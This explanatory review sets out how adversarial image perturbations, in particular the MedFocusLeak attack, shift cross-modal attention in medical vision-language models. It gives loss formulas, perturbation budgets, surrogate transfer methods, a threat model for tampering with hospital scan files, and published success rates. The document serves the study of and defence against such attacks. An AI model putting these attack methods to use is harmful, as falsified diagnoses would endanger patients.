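# Adversarial manipulation of cross-modal attention in medical vision-language models

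## How medical vision-language models read images and how they are attacked

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes a medical image and text as input. It produces either new text, such as an answer or a list of findings, or a score for how well the image and text match. Developers train these models on chest X-rays, CT and MRI slices, skin and retinal photographs, and microscope images, paired with reports or captions. Like other networks that process images, medical VLMs are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to the input meant to produce a wrong output.

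Some of these attacks target cross-modal attention, through which the text inside the model gathers information from the image. The attacker alters the image so that attention moves from the region that holds the evidence for the diagnosis to the background, and the model then gives a plausible but wrong answer. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presented one such attack, called MedFocusLeak. Whether the shift in attention causes the wrong diagnosis or only accompanies it is a separate question, and what that question means depends on where in a model attention occurs.

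### From X-ray to answer

MedGemma, a family of open models from Google, is a convenient example because anyone can download the weights and inspect each step. Suppose a user gives the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. In one such case from *RadSight* (2026), a paper on radiology image understanding, the reference box covers about 2% of the image.

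Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. A vision encoder with about 400 million parameters turns each patch into a vector. The encoder combines information across patches, so each patch's vector also includes some information about its surroundings. The model then averages neighbouring vectors in groups of 16, which leaves a grid of 16 by 16, and a linear projection converts these 256 vectors to the width the language model uses. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this arithmetic for Gemma 3, the general-purpose model whose architecture MedGemma 1.5 shares.

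The 256 vectors are the patch tokens. Each represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and the pneumothorax covers about the area of five such squares. Fine detail can be lost before the language model receives any tokens. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed resolution can make small objects disappear from high-resolution images. A CT scan needs far more tokens because each slice adds another 256. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google capped CT input at 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens.

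The question becomes a series of text tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The language model, a stack of 34 layers, processes the patch tokens and text tokens together and writes its answer one token at a time. For an image $I$, a prompt $x$ and an answer of $M$ tokens, Ghosh and colleagues treat the probability of the whole answer as a product with one factor for each token:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_M \mid I, x) = P(y_1 \mid I, x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid I, x, y_1) \cdots P(y_M \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{M-1}).$$

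Each factor is the probability of one token, given the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. Once the model has written "no", the rest of the sentence depends on that word as well as on the X-ray.

### The attention formula and the attention map

In each layer, learned matrices compute three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. Token $i$ compares its query with the key of each token $j$ that it may attend to, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one:

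$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, which the layer uses to update token $i$. As an invented example, suppose the scores are 4 for the five patch tokens over the pneumothorax and 0 for the other 251. Those five then receive 52% of the weight, compared with 2% if it were spread evenly. Because the weights add up to one, the five lose weight when scores elsewhere rise, even if their own scores stay the same.

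An attention map shows these weights as a heatmap over the image. Every layer contains several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism with their own matrices, so a model produces many maps for each word, and researchers must pick some or average them. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, took the weights from the last text token to MedGemma's 256 patch tokens, averaged them over all heads and over layers 10 to 20, and kept the top tenth, which is about 26 patches. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of how rewording a question changes the answer, describes nearly the same procedure and interpolates the 16-by-16 grid to the size of the X-ray, which makes the heatmap look much finer than the data behind it.

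An attention map leaves out the value vectors, so a patch that appears bright on the map may have added little to the output. Its token may also carry information from another part of the image. Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the region that holds the evidence, and measuring it requires an intervention. In an occlusion test, for example, researchers hide part of the image and measure how much the answer changes.

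### Three designs

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has separate encoders for images and text. Each encoder produces a vector, and the model outputs the similarity between the two vectors. To classify a scan, a user supplies the names of the candidate conditions and takes the one with the highest score. MedSigLIP is a medical model of this type and, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), is also MedGemma's vision encoder. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared MedSigLIP with MedGemma on four sets of skin images, using the same class names. MedSigLIP alone was more accurate on all four, by an average of 10.26 percentage points, which suggests that the language model receives useful visual information that it does not use.

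A CLIP-style model has no cross-modal attention in the strict sense. Its image encoder computes attention between patches, but no text token attends to a patch, and the model compares image and text only in the final score. An attacker who computes the attack on CLIP models alone therefore needs an added component to supply text-to-patch weights.

Models with cross-attention layers keep the image and the text in separate streams and join them in those layers, where text tokens supply the queries and image patch tokens supply the keys and values. Each text token's attention weights over the patches alone sum to one, so an attack can change how the token distributes its attention across the image but not the total attention the image receives. *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026) uses a related design to fuse 49 image tokens from a chest X-ray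 with up to 128 tokens from the radiology report. "Co-attention" usually means that the image tokens can query the text as well.

MedGemma is one of the models that put image and text tokens in a single sequence. *PaliGemma* (2024), which describes an earlier Google model, gives the typical order as image tokens, then the prompt, then the answer. These models have only ordinary self-attention, so their cross-modal attention is the part of the attention matrix where the rows are text tokens and the columns are image patch tokens. Patches and words share the same total attention weight, so the image as a whole can lose weight to the text. The patch tokens also keep changing inside the language model. In Gemma 3 they attend to one another in both directions, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. In PaliGemma they also attend to the prompt, so the question can change the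 image representation before the answer begins.

Researchers do not always distinguish between these designs. *PSF-Med* refers to MedGemma's "cross-attention layers" in the same passage that describes the image tokens as coming before the text tokens. Newer models are even harder to classify. T5Gemma 2 merges self-attention and cross-attention in its decoder. Gemma 4 12B, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), feeds pixel patches to the language model without a vision encoder. A result about "attention" in one VLM may therefore concern a quantity that another VLM lacks.

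### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that differs from the original $x$ by a small perturbation $\delta$ and changes the model's output. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) expresses the limit on the perturbation's size as $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With $p = \infty$, a common choice for images, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A budget of 16/255 lets each pixel of an 8-bit image become up to 16 steps brighter or darker on a scale from 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one that the attacker has chosen.

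An attacker who can compute gradients can calculate how each pixel affects a loss, a number that measures progress towards the attacker's goal, and change the pixels accordingly. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and, after each one, trims any perturbation that exceeds the budget. The loss may depend on the model's final answer or its internal features, and some attacks add an attention-shift objective, which rewards moving attention away from the diagnostic region.

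The effect of an attack depends heavily on its budget. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort chest X-rays with accompanying text into normal and abnormal. A ten-step gradient attack on the images lowered one combined model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, from 94.94 to 90.54 at a budget of about 8/255, and to 18.67 at 0.2 (51/255). The score of an image-only classifier fell to zero at the smaller budget. Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that a second modality makes a model more robust, but their text input included the radiologist's findings and impression, which often amount to the diagnosis. A VLM that receives only an image and a question doesn't have that information.

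### Access to the model and to the image

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. This is normal for open models. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026), for example, offers developers Google's latest medical model for use on servers or offline devices. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are examples, since OpenAI has not disclosed their architecture or image encoder (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025). Jain and colleagues also describe a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows one component. A hospital product that joined the public MedSigLIP encoder to a private language model would be an example. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture.

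An attacker who lacks gradients from the target model can use surrogates, which are models the attacker holds. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogates and then gives the altered image to the target. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks to feature representations that different models share.

"Black-box" covers quite different assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues assume an attacker who can make few or no queries to the target, knows common pre-processing steps, and can alter both the image and the prompt. In their setting, the provider may limit queries and keep logs. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) assumes a more restricted attacker, who cannot see the target's outputs or interact with it while preparing the perturbation.

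Besides any access to the model, the attacker must be able to alter the image. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the attacker can perturb a scan, but they don't specify who the attacker is or where they gain access. Anyone who can write to the file between the scanner and the model could do it. That might be an intruder or an employee with access to the hospital's image archive, a supplier whose software converts or forwards scans, or a person who uploads a scan to an online service. Reported success rates therefore apply only once an attacker controls the file, and they don't measure how often that happens.

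An attacker's options also depend on whether they edit the raw scan or the picture made from it. MedGemma 1.5 converts CT densities, measured in Hounsfield units, into a colour picture by assigning a different density range to each colour channel. A change of 16 brightness steps equals about 5 Hounsfield units in the blue channel and about 128 in the red. An attacker who edits the converted picture can set each channel independently, but editing the raw scan changes a single density value at each point, which determines all the channels. Ghosh and colleagues assume an image already in the model's input format, which gives the attacker more freedom.

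### What an attack can damage

An attack may damage localisation, the final diagnosis or the written reasoning, alone or together. Localisation is the model's statement of where a finding lies, usually as a box. Researchers score it by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and reference boxes divided by the total area they cover. For the pneumothorax described earlier, *RadSight* shows a box from the model Hulu-Med that contains the whole reference box but is about 16 times as large, for an IoU of 0.06. Such errors can occur without an attack. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) found that models regularly drew organ-sized boxes for small lesions, and that some models confused left and right.

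Localisation and diagnosis scores can change independently. Google added training images with bounding boxes for MedGemma 1.5, and the mean IoU on chest X-rays rose from 3.1% with MedGemma 1 to 38.0%. The average F1 score for five conditions on the CheXpert X-ray collection barely changed, from 48.1 to 48.2. Whether a model draws the correct box after an attack is therefore weak evidence of whether its diagnosis has changed.

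A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the series of steps it writes before its answer. GEMeX, a chest X-ray collection that *MedLVR* (2026) uses, supplies an answer, a written explanation and a region box for each of 717,778 questions, so a researcher could score all three on the same case. An attacked model might describe the correct part of the lung but name the wrong disease, or reach the correct disease through steps that refer to something absent from the scan. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, an error in the reasoning can carry over into the diagnosis, though a wrong diagnosis can also have other causes.

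Attention weights are internal to the model and do not appear in these outputs. An attack that changes an attention map can harm a patient only if it also changes the model's written output.

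## Why moving attention can hide evidence, in theory

Jain and colleagues write that an attacker can manipulate attention either by adding features that draw it to misleading parts of the input or by suppressing attention to the parts that matter. Because attention weights add up to one, drawing attention to the background also takes it away from the diagnostic region.

### The attention-shift loss

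MedFocusLeak includes an attention-shift objective based on this property. Ghosh and colleagues take an averaged map of cross-modal attention and use a mask to divide it into two totals, $A_{\text{diag}}$ for the diagnostic region and $A_{\text{bg}}$ for the background. The loss is the difference between their logarithms:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \log A_{\text{diag}} - \log A_{\text{bg}}.$$

The attack minimizes this loss. The first term falls when the diagnostic region loses attention. The second is subtracted, so the loss also falls when the background gains attention. If the map covers only image patches, the two totals add up to one, so changing one changes the other. The loss is zero when the regions receive equal attention and negative when the background receives more.

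In a model where patches and words share the attention weight, the loss measures only how the image's portion is divided between the two regions. If half the attention on each region moved to the words, the loss would stay the same, although the model would be using the image less.

The logarithms also affect how easily an attacker can lower the loss. With $s_j$ as the score of patch $j$ in a single attention head, the denominator of the softmax cancels:

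$$L_{\text{attn}} = \log \sum_{j \in \text{diag}} e^{s_j} - \log \sum_{j \in \text{bg}} e^{s_j}.$$

Adding 1 to every background score therefore lowers the loss by 1, whatever the starting scores. An attack that used the diagnostic region's share directly would progress slowly at first if that share were close to 100%, because small changes in the scores would hardly affect the share.

Two details of the published method are unclear. Ghosh and colleagues say that the map comes from the "final multimodal fusion block", but the four surrogates they name are CLIP models, which have no such block. They also use the same symbol for both the background mask and the background squares that the attack is allowed to alter. Taken literally, the formula treats everything outside those squares as diagnostic, including untouched background. The loss could then fall because attention moved from one part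 of the background to another.

Besides the attention-shift loss, the attack includes a term that changes the selected squares so that their features resemble those of a target image, which Ghosh and colleagues build from the text of a wrong diagnosis. The attack can therefore change both where the model attends and the features it processes there.

### Dilution and replacement

A small invented example separates these two effects. Suppose an image has 16 patches, and one text token attends to them through one head. Four diagnostic patches have a score of 2 and twelve background patches have a score of 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the diagnostic region's share is

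$$\frac{4 \times 7.39}{4 \times 7.39 + 12 \times 1} = \frac{29.56}{41.56} = 0.71.$$

The background has the other 29%, so the loss is $\log(0.71/0.29)$, or 0.90. The attacker then raises the scores of two background patches to 4. Each contributes $e^4$, about 54.6, so the denominator grows to 148.75. The diagnostic patches still contribute 29.56, but that is now 20% of the total, so the loss falls to −1.39.

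The information the text token receives also depends on the value vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number: +1 for evidence of disease, 0 for neutral background and −1 for evidence against the disease. Before the attack, the weighted sum is 0.71. If the two altered patches are neutral, it falls to 0.20. This effect is dilution, in which the evidence stays in the image and keeps the same value but makes up less of what the token receives.

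If the altered patches carry a false finding with a value of −1, the sum becomes 0.199 − 0.734, or about −0.54. This is replacement, because the false evidence outweighs the true evidence. The table also includes a case where the attacker plants the false finding without changing the attention scores.

| Case | Share of 4 diagnostic patches | Share of 2 altered patches | Loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
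| Original image | 71% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Higher scores, neutral content | 20% | 73% | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| Higher scores, false finding | 20% | 73% | −1.39 | −0.54 |
| False finding, original scores | 71% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The false finding has little effect while the two patches hold only 5% of the weight. In this example, the sum turns negative once the scores of the altered patches pass about 2.7. In theory, then, an attack that already plants misleading features could benefit from an added attention-shift objective.

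Dilution can bring the sum close to zero but cannot make it negative. Dilution could plausibly make a model miss a disease, since a model with weak visual evidence may fall back on the answer that its training and the prompt make likely. It is harder to explain by dilution alone why a model would invent a specific finding, unless the model tends to report that finding by default.

The attention map and the loss are identical in the two middle rows, so neither can distinguish dilution from replacement. An occlusion test on the altered patches would not help either, because removing both patches from the calculation would return the diagnostic share to 75% in each case. Separating the two effects requires changing the values while keeping the weights fixed, as in value-exchange experiments.

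### From heatmaps to attention weights

Attacks on attention predate medical VLMs. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, attacked ordinary image classifiers with a method called Attack on Attention. They had noticed that different networks produced similar heatmaps for the same image, so they expected an attack on one network's heatmap to transfer to others.

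"Attention" meant something different in that work. The heatmaps came from a form of relevance propagation, which works backwards from a network's output for one class to estimate how much each pixel contributed. They did not show softmax weights, and most of the networks were convolutional, with no query and key vectors.

Chen and colleagues compared several losses. A "suppress" loss reduced the total size of the heatmap for the correct class. A "distract" loss made the normalised heatmap differ as much as possible from the original, so that the network would concentrate on irrelevant regions. A logarithmic loss had nearly the same form as the one in MedFocusLeak:

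$$L_{\log} = \log \|h(x, y_{\text{correct}})\|_1 - \log \|h(x, y_{\text{second}})\|_1.$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the heatmap for image $x$ and class $y$, and the double bars mean the sum of its absolute values. The formula compares the correct class with the class that has the second-highest probability, over the whole image, whereas MedFocusLeak compares two regions in one map. An attacker could minimise the 2020 loss without moving the heatmap's focus.

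Chen and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet50 for 1,000 samples and tested the resulting images on seven other networks. An ordinary attack on the classification loss fooled DenseNet121 67.8% of the time and NASNetLarge 28.4%. The logarithmic loss raised these rates to 74.9% and 36.3%, and combining it with the classification loss raised them to 78.7% and 41.0%. The distract loss, which is closer to the later idea of moving attention between regions, reached only 67.1% and 31.0%.

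These results support the claim that heatmap losses can improve transfer, but they are weaker evidence that a network fails because it attends to the wrong part of the image. A heatmap computed backwards from a class score depends on that score, so attacking the heatmap also partly attacks the network's prediction.

Later attacks targeted the actual attention weights in vision transformers, which use attention between image patches. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack called Attention-Fool. It overwrites a small square of the image, without trying to hide the change, to make that square's key more similar to the other tokens' queries. In trained transformers, the queries and keys can form two clusters that are far apart, so moving a single key towards the queries can make it the best match for almost all of them.

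Lovisotto and colleagues studied this effect in a simplified model with random tokens. They counted an attack as successful when at least 95% of the queries gave one key at least 99% of their attention weight. Attacks succeeded with smaller changes when the vectors had more dimensions, the query and key matrices had larger weights, or the average input was further from zero. Trained vision transformers often meet these conditions.

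Their analysis also explains why ordinary attacks may leave attention largely unchanged. An attacker's gradient can pass through the attention weights or through the value vectors. In most layers of the models they examined, the typical contribution through the weights was about one-twentieth of that through the values. An attack aimed only at the final answer therefore tends to change what the patches contain and treats the weights as almost constant.

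Adding an attention objective to the attack made a large difference in some models. With a square covering 0.5% of the image, an ordinary attack reduced the accuracy of the classifier ViT-B from 85.0% to 13.5%, and adding the attention objective reduced it further to 2.6%. For another classifier, DeiT-B, accuracy was 36.0% under the ordinary attack and 33.7% with the attention objective.

The experiment closest to the theory of hidden evidence used DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised the square for attention alone, with no term for the model's output. In one version of DETR, this reduced mean average precision, a combined measure of detection quality, from 54.4 to 2.05, while an ordinary attack with a square of the same size reduced it to 31.8. The researchers ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the square, so the missing objects were elsewhere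 in the image and their pixels were intact.

With the smallest square, however, the attention-only attack was slightly weaker than the ordinary one on one version of DETR and clearly weaker on another. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the attention weights. The attack's objective covered only attention, but overwriting the square also changed its value vector, so the objects could have disappeared through dilution, replacement or both.

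### Attention sinks

A patch can also receive a lot of attention while contributing almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. They first noticed sinks in language models, which often give large weights to punctuation and to the marker at the start of a text. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation, which is again that the weights must add up to one. When a token has little to gather from the rest of the sequence, the surplus weight still has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are always available.

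*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found attention sinks among the image patches of VLMs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches received high attention weights whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches lay in the background. The sinks' vectors had extreme values in the same few fixed dimensions as the vector for the start-of-text marker.

To test whether these sink patches mattered, Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from receiving information from them. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches caused a significant drop. They also multiplied each attention weight by its transformed value vector and measured the length of the result. By this measure, the sinks contributed much less than other patches despite their high weights.

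A bright spot in the background is therefore normal in some models and not a sign of an attack. Sinks also complicate the attention-shift loss, which counts all background weight equally. An attacker could lower the loss by sending more weight to a patch that already acts as a sink. This would dilute the evidence in a head that was attending to the lesion, but in a head that was gathering nothing useful, it would change the attention map and might not change the answer.

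Sinks may also differ between the surrogate and the target. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that vision encoders have their own sinks, but the language model largely ignores those tokens and gives high attention to a different set. The language model's visual sinks have nearly the same vectors from one image to the next, even before its first layer. An attack that creates a sink in a surrogate's vision encoder may therefore fail to create one in the target's language model.

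Wang and colleagues argue that sinks in a model's written answer collect a summary of the image and the earlier text, and that later words rely on this summary instead of the image. In LLaVA-1.5's responses, up to 73.5% of the sinks were tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation marks and articles. These sinks' vectors resembled the whole input more closely than other tokens' vectors did. Wang and colleagues designed an attack based on this idea.

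This is compatible with the finding that visual sinks hold almost no information, because the two papers studied different tokens. Image patches can hold little information even when a full stop in the answer holds a summary. The link between sinks and false statements also rests partly on timing. Wang and colleagues found that sinks appeared where answers shifted from describing the image to looser associations, a pattern also present in the training examples. A sink might cause that shift or only coincide with it.

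### Where the simple argument is incomplete

The example with 16 patches gives every value vector the same length. In real models the lengths vary, and a long vector can make up for a small weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) illustrates this with a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. If the diagnostic patches in the example had values of +4, they would still contribute 0.79 after their share of attention fell to 20%.

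*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in the text model BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. The token that separates paragraphs received very large weights, but the vectors it contributed were short. Across the model's heads, the correlation between the separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69. The short vectors largely cancelled out the large weights, so the weights alone exaggerated the token's importance.

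An attack may also redirect only some of a model's many heads. Suppose eight heads each contribute 0.71 to the same evidence. If an attack reduces one head's contribution to 0.20, the total falls by only 9%. If it reduces that contribution to −0.54, the total falls by 22% but stays well above zero. To hide the evidence, an attack must therefore redirect several heads or one on which the answer depends heavily. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted all heads and layers together in their attacks on classifiers because they could not know in advance which were vulnerable.

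MedFocusLeak averages the attention weights before taking the logarithms, so the exact rule for a single head, that adding 1 to the background scores lowers the loss by 1, no longer holds. If a head puts nearly all its weight on the lesion, a small change in the scores barely changes its weights, so it contributes little to the attack's gradient. Other heads may therefore shift the average while the weights of the lesion-focused head stay the same.

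Heads also have different functions, as Kang and colleagues found when they moved 60% of the attention weight on the sinks to other image patches. When they did this only in heads that already focused on image content, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the MM-Vet benchmark rose from 31.1 to 33.7. The model could no longer produce responses and scored zero when they did it in every head.

Residual connections can also make evidence harder to hide, because each layer adds its attention output to the vector a token already has. If a text token's vector picked up evidence of a pneumothorax in an early layer, that evidence can remain there after later layers attend elsewhere. An attention shift in the final fusion block, where Ghosh and colleagues measure attention, might therefore come too late to hide the evidence.

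The example also leaves out the mixing of information between patches in the vision encoder. If a background token carries some evidence about the lesion, moving attention to that token does not completely hide the evidence. Altered background pixels can also change the tokens of the diagnostic region, even when the lesion's own pixels are untouched. If the attack changed the values of the four diagnostic patches from +1 to −0.5 without changing any attention weights, the weighted sum would fall from 0.71 to −0.36, and the answer could be wrong even though the attention map stayed the same.

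There is some evidence that value vectors are the easier target. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, computed separate attacks on the attention weights, queries, keys and values inside vision encoders. Each attack produced one perturbation for use on many images. The values in the middle layers were generally the most vulnerable, and attacks on them had these success rates in image classification:

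| Component attacked in the middle layers | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention weights | 88.3% | 67.5% | 80.2% |
| Queries | 35.8% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Keys | 48.0% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Values | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the middle layers combine information from across the image, and that the values carry this information to the language model. But their experiment concerned attention between image patches, not attention from text to patches. Queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, were also nearly as vulnerable as values in two of the three models.

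The success rates may partly reflect how easy each component is to attack. An attack on the values in all layers of LLaVA-1.5 succeeded only 21.8% of the time, even though it included the same middle layers. Attention weights may be especially hard to attack, given the weak gradients that Lovisotto and colleagues found. They could therefore have a strong influence on the answer even if attacks on them have a low success rate.

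## A transfer experiment that moves attention to the background

In theory, a false finding planted in the background does more damage when the model also attends to it. The MedFocusLeak attack plants such a finding and shifts the model's attention to it. Ghosh and colleagues presented the attack in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and tested it on six VLMs they had not used to compute it. The tables in the conference paper contain the same numbers as their April preprint, including several that conflict with each other.

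### How the attack alters a scan

The attack starts from a written finding. A language model, which Ghosh and colleagues call GPT 4.0, edits a few words to change the diagnosis but not the type of scan. For example, it might change "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate".

The attack then draws the words of this false finding on a blank white image and alternately adjusts the pixels and the wording. The attacked scan is supposed to imitate the features of the resulting target image, without having the words pasted onto it.

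MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, outlines the diagnostic region. The attack selects the largest squares that fit outside this outline and changes only the pixels inside them, by at most 16/255. It adjusts these pixels so that the four CLIP surrogates extract similar features from random crops of the scan and from the target image. Ghosh and colleagues added the attention-shift objective because a model might otherwise keep relying on the diseased area and ignore the planted content.

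The pixels in the outlined region stay the same, so the experiment can test whether moving attention hides intact evidence, but only if the outlines are accurate. If MedSAM marked one lesion and missed another, the attack could alter the missed lesion as if it were background. Ghosh and colleagues do not compare the outlines with regions marked by radiologists. They acknowledge that the attack needs good segmentation, and they expect it to work less well on pathology slides, which have little background.

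The CLIP surrogates lack the fusion block that the attention-shift loss needs. The step that adjusts the wording of the false finding also uses features from a fusion module, along with a loss from a language model. Ghosh and colleagues name no other surrogate, so it is unclear what they measured as attention or in which model.

The paper is also not entirely clear about what the target models received. According to the evaluation protocol, each model got the same prompt for the clean scan as for the attacked scan. But the conclusion describes changes to "both image and text inputs", and the captions of the examples attribute the errors to altered text. Most likely, the altered text was used only to help build the target image. If the prompts also changed, the new wording of the question might have caused the wrong answers.

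### The experiment and its scores

Ghosh and colleagues collected 1,000 images with reference findings from three public datasets: MIMIC-CXR for chest X-rays, SkinCAP for skin images, and MedTrinity for CT, MRI, mammography and ultrasound. They mention seven image types but report results for six.

The target models were two general open models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL 8B), two medical models (BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1) and two closed commercial models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For comparison, the researchers ran five earlier transfer attacks:

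- Attack Bard, which researchers developed to test Google's former chatbot Bard
- AttackVLM, which matches image features using CLIP and a similar model called BLIP
- AnyAttack, which learns to generate perturbations from unlabelled images
- M-Attack, which combines feature matching with strong data augmentation
- FOA-Attack, which matches the features of small parts of an image as well as the whole

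The main score is MTR, short for Medical Text Adversarial Score. GPT 4.0 compares a model's answer for the clean scan with its answer for the attacked scan and rates the change from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.9 or more means that a critical diagnostic detail changed in a plausible way. An answer with the same clinical meaning should get 0.2 or 0.3. Answers that switch to another type of scan or add unrelated medical information should get 0.1 or less, and Ghosh and colleagues count them as failed attacks.

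AvgSim measures how similar the attacked scans are to the originals. MedCLIP, a medical image-text model, turns each image into a vector, and AvgSim is the average cosine similarity between each attacked scan's vector and its original's. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Ghosh and colleagues do not give the similarity between scans of different patients, so it is hard to know how small a change 0.85 represents.

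MAS, the Medical Attack Score, combines the other two. With the equal weights that the paper specifies, its formula reduces to a geometric mean:

$$\text{MAS} = \sqrt{\text{MTR} \times \text{AvgSim}}.$$

An attack therefore needs to change the answer and preserve the image to get a high MAS.

### Results by model and image type

MedFocusLeak had the highest MTR on all six models:

| Attack | InternVL | Qwen2.5-VL | BioMedLlama-Vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 | GPT-5 |
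|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack Bard | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| AnyAttack | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| AttackVLM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| M-Attack | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| FOA-Attack | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| MedFocusLeak | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Its lead over the best earlier attack ranged from 0.05 on MedVLM-R1 to 0.10 on InternVL. It also preserved the images best by the researchers' AvgSim measure, scoring 0.85, compared with 0.83 for AttackVLM and 0.59 for FOA-Attack, the lowest.

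MedFocusLeak's MTR was also the highest for every combination of model and image type:

| Image type | InternVL | Qwen2.5-VL | BioMedLlama-Vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-ray | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Dermoscopy | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Mammography | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| MRI | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
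| Ultrasound | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| CT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly varied with image type, but those for BioMedLlama-Vision ranged from 0.29 on mammograms to 0.93 on MRI scans. Since the attack used the same surrogates throughout, this spread is probably due more to the model than to the attack. On MRI scans, even the weakest of the six attacks scored 0.81 against BioMedLlama-Vision.

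The AvgSim values barely vary between image types. MedFocusLeak has 0.85 for every type, including chest X-rays, skin images and mammograms, and four of the five earlier attacks also have a single value throughout. It would be surprising if perturbations affected such different images equally. A simpler explanation is that the tables repeat one overall average, in which case the MAS for each image type combines that type's MTR with an AvgSim averaged across all types.

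In a smaller experiment, Ghosh and colleagues tested classification instead of written findings. They attacked 100 chest X-rays and counted a success when the attack led a model to choose the wrong class. MedFocusLeak again did better than M-Attack and FOA-Attack on every model, and its success rate on BioMedLlama-Vision was above 0.9. Ghosh and colleagues do not say how often the models chose the wrong class without an attack.

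### Removing the attention-shift objective

The most relevant evidence for the role of attention comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the effect. Ghosh and colleagues ran the attack without its attention-shift objective on three of the target models. They also tested the full attack with smaller perturbation budgets:

| Version of the attack | AvgSim | MTR on Qwen2.5-VL | MTR on Gemini 2.5 Pro | MTR on MedVLM-R1 |
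|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full attack, 16/255 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| No attention-shift objective, 16/255 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Full attack, 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Full attack, 4/255 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

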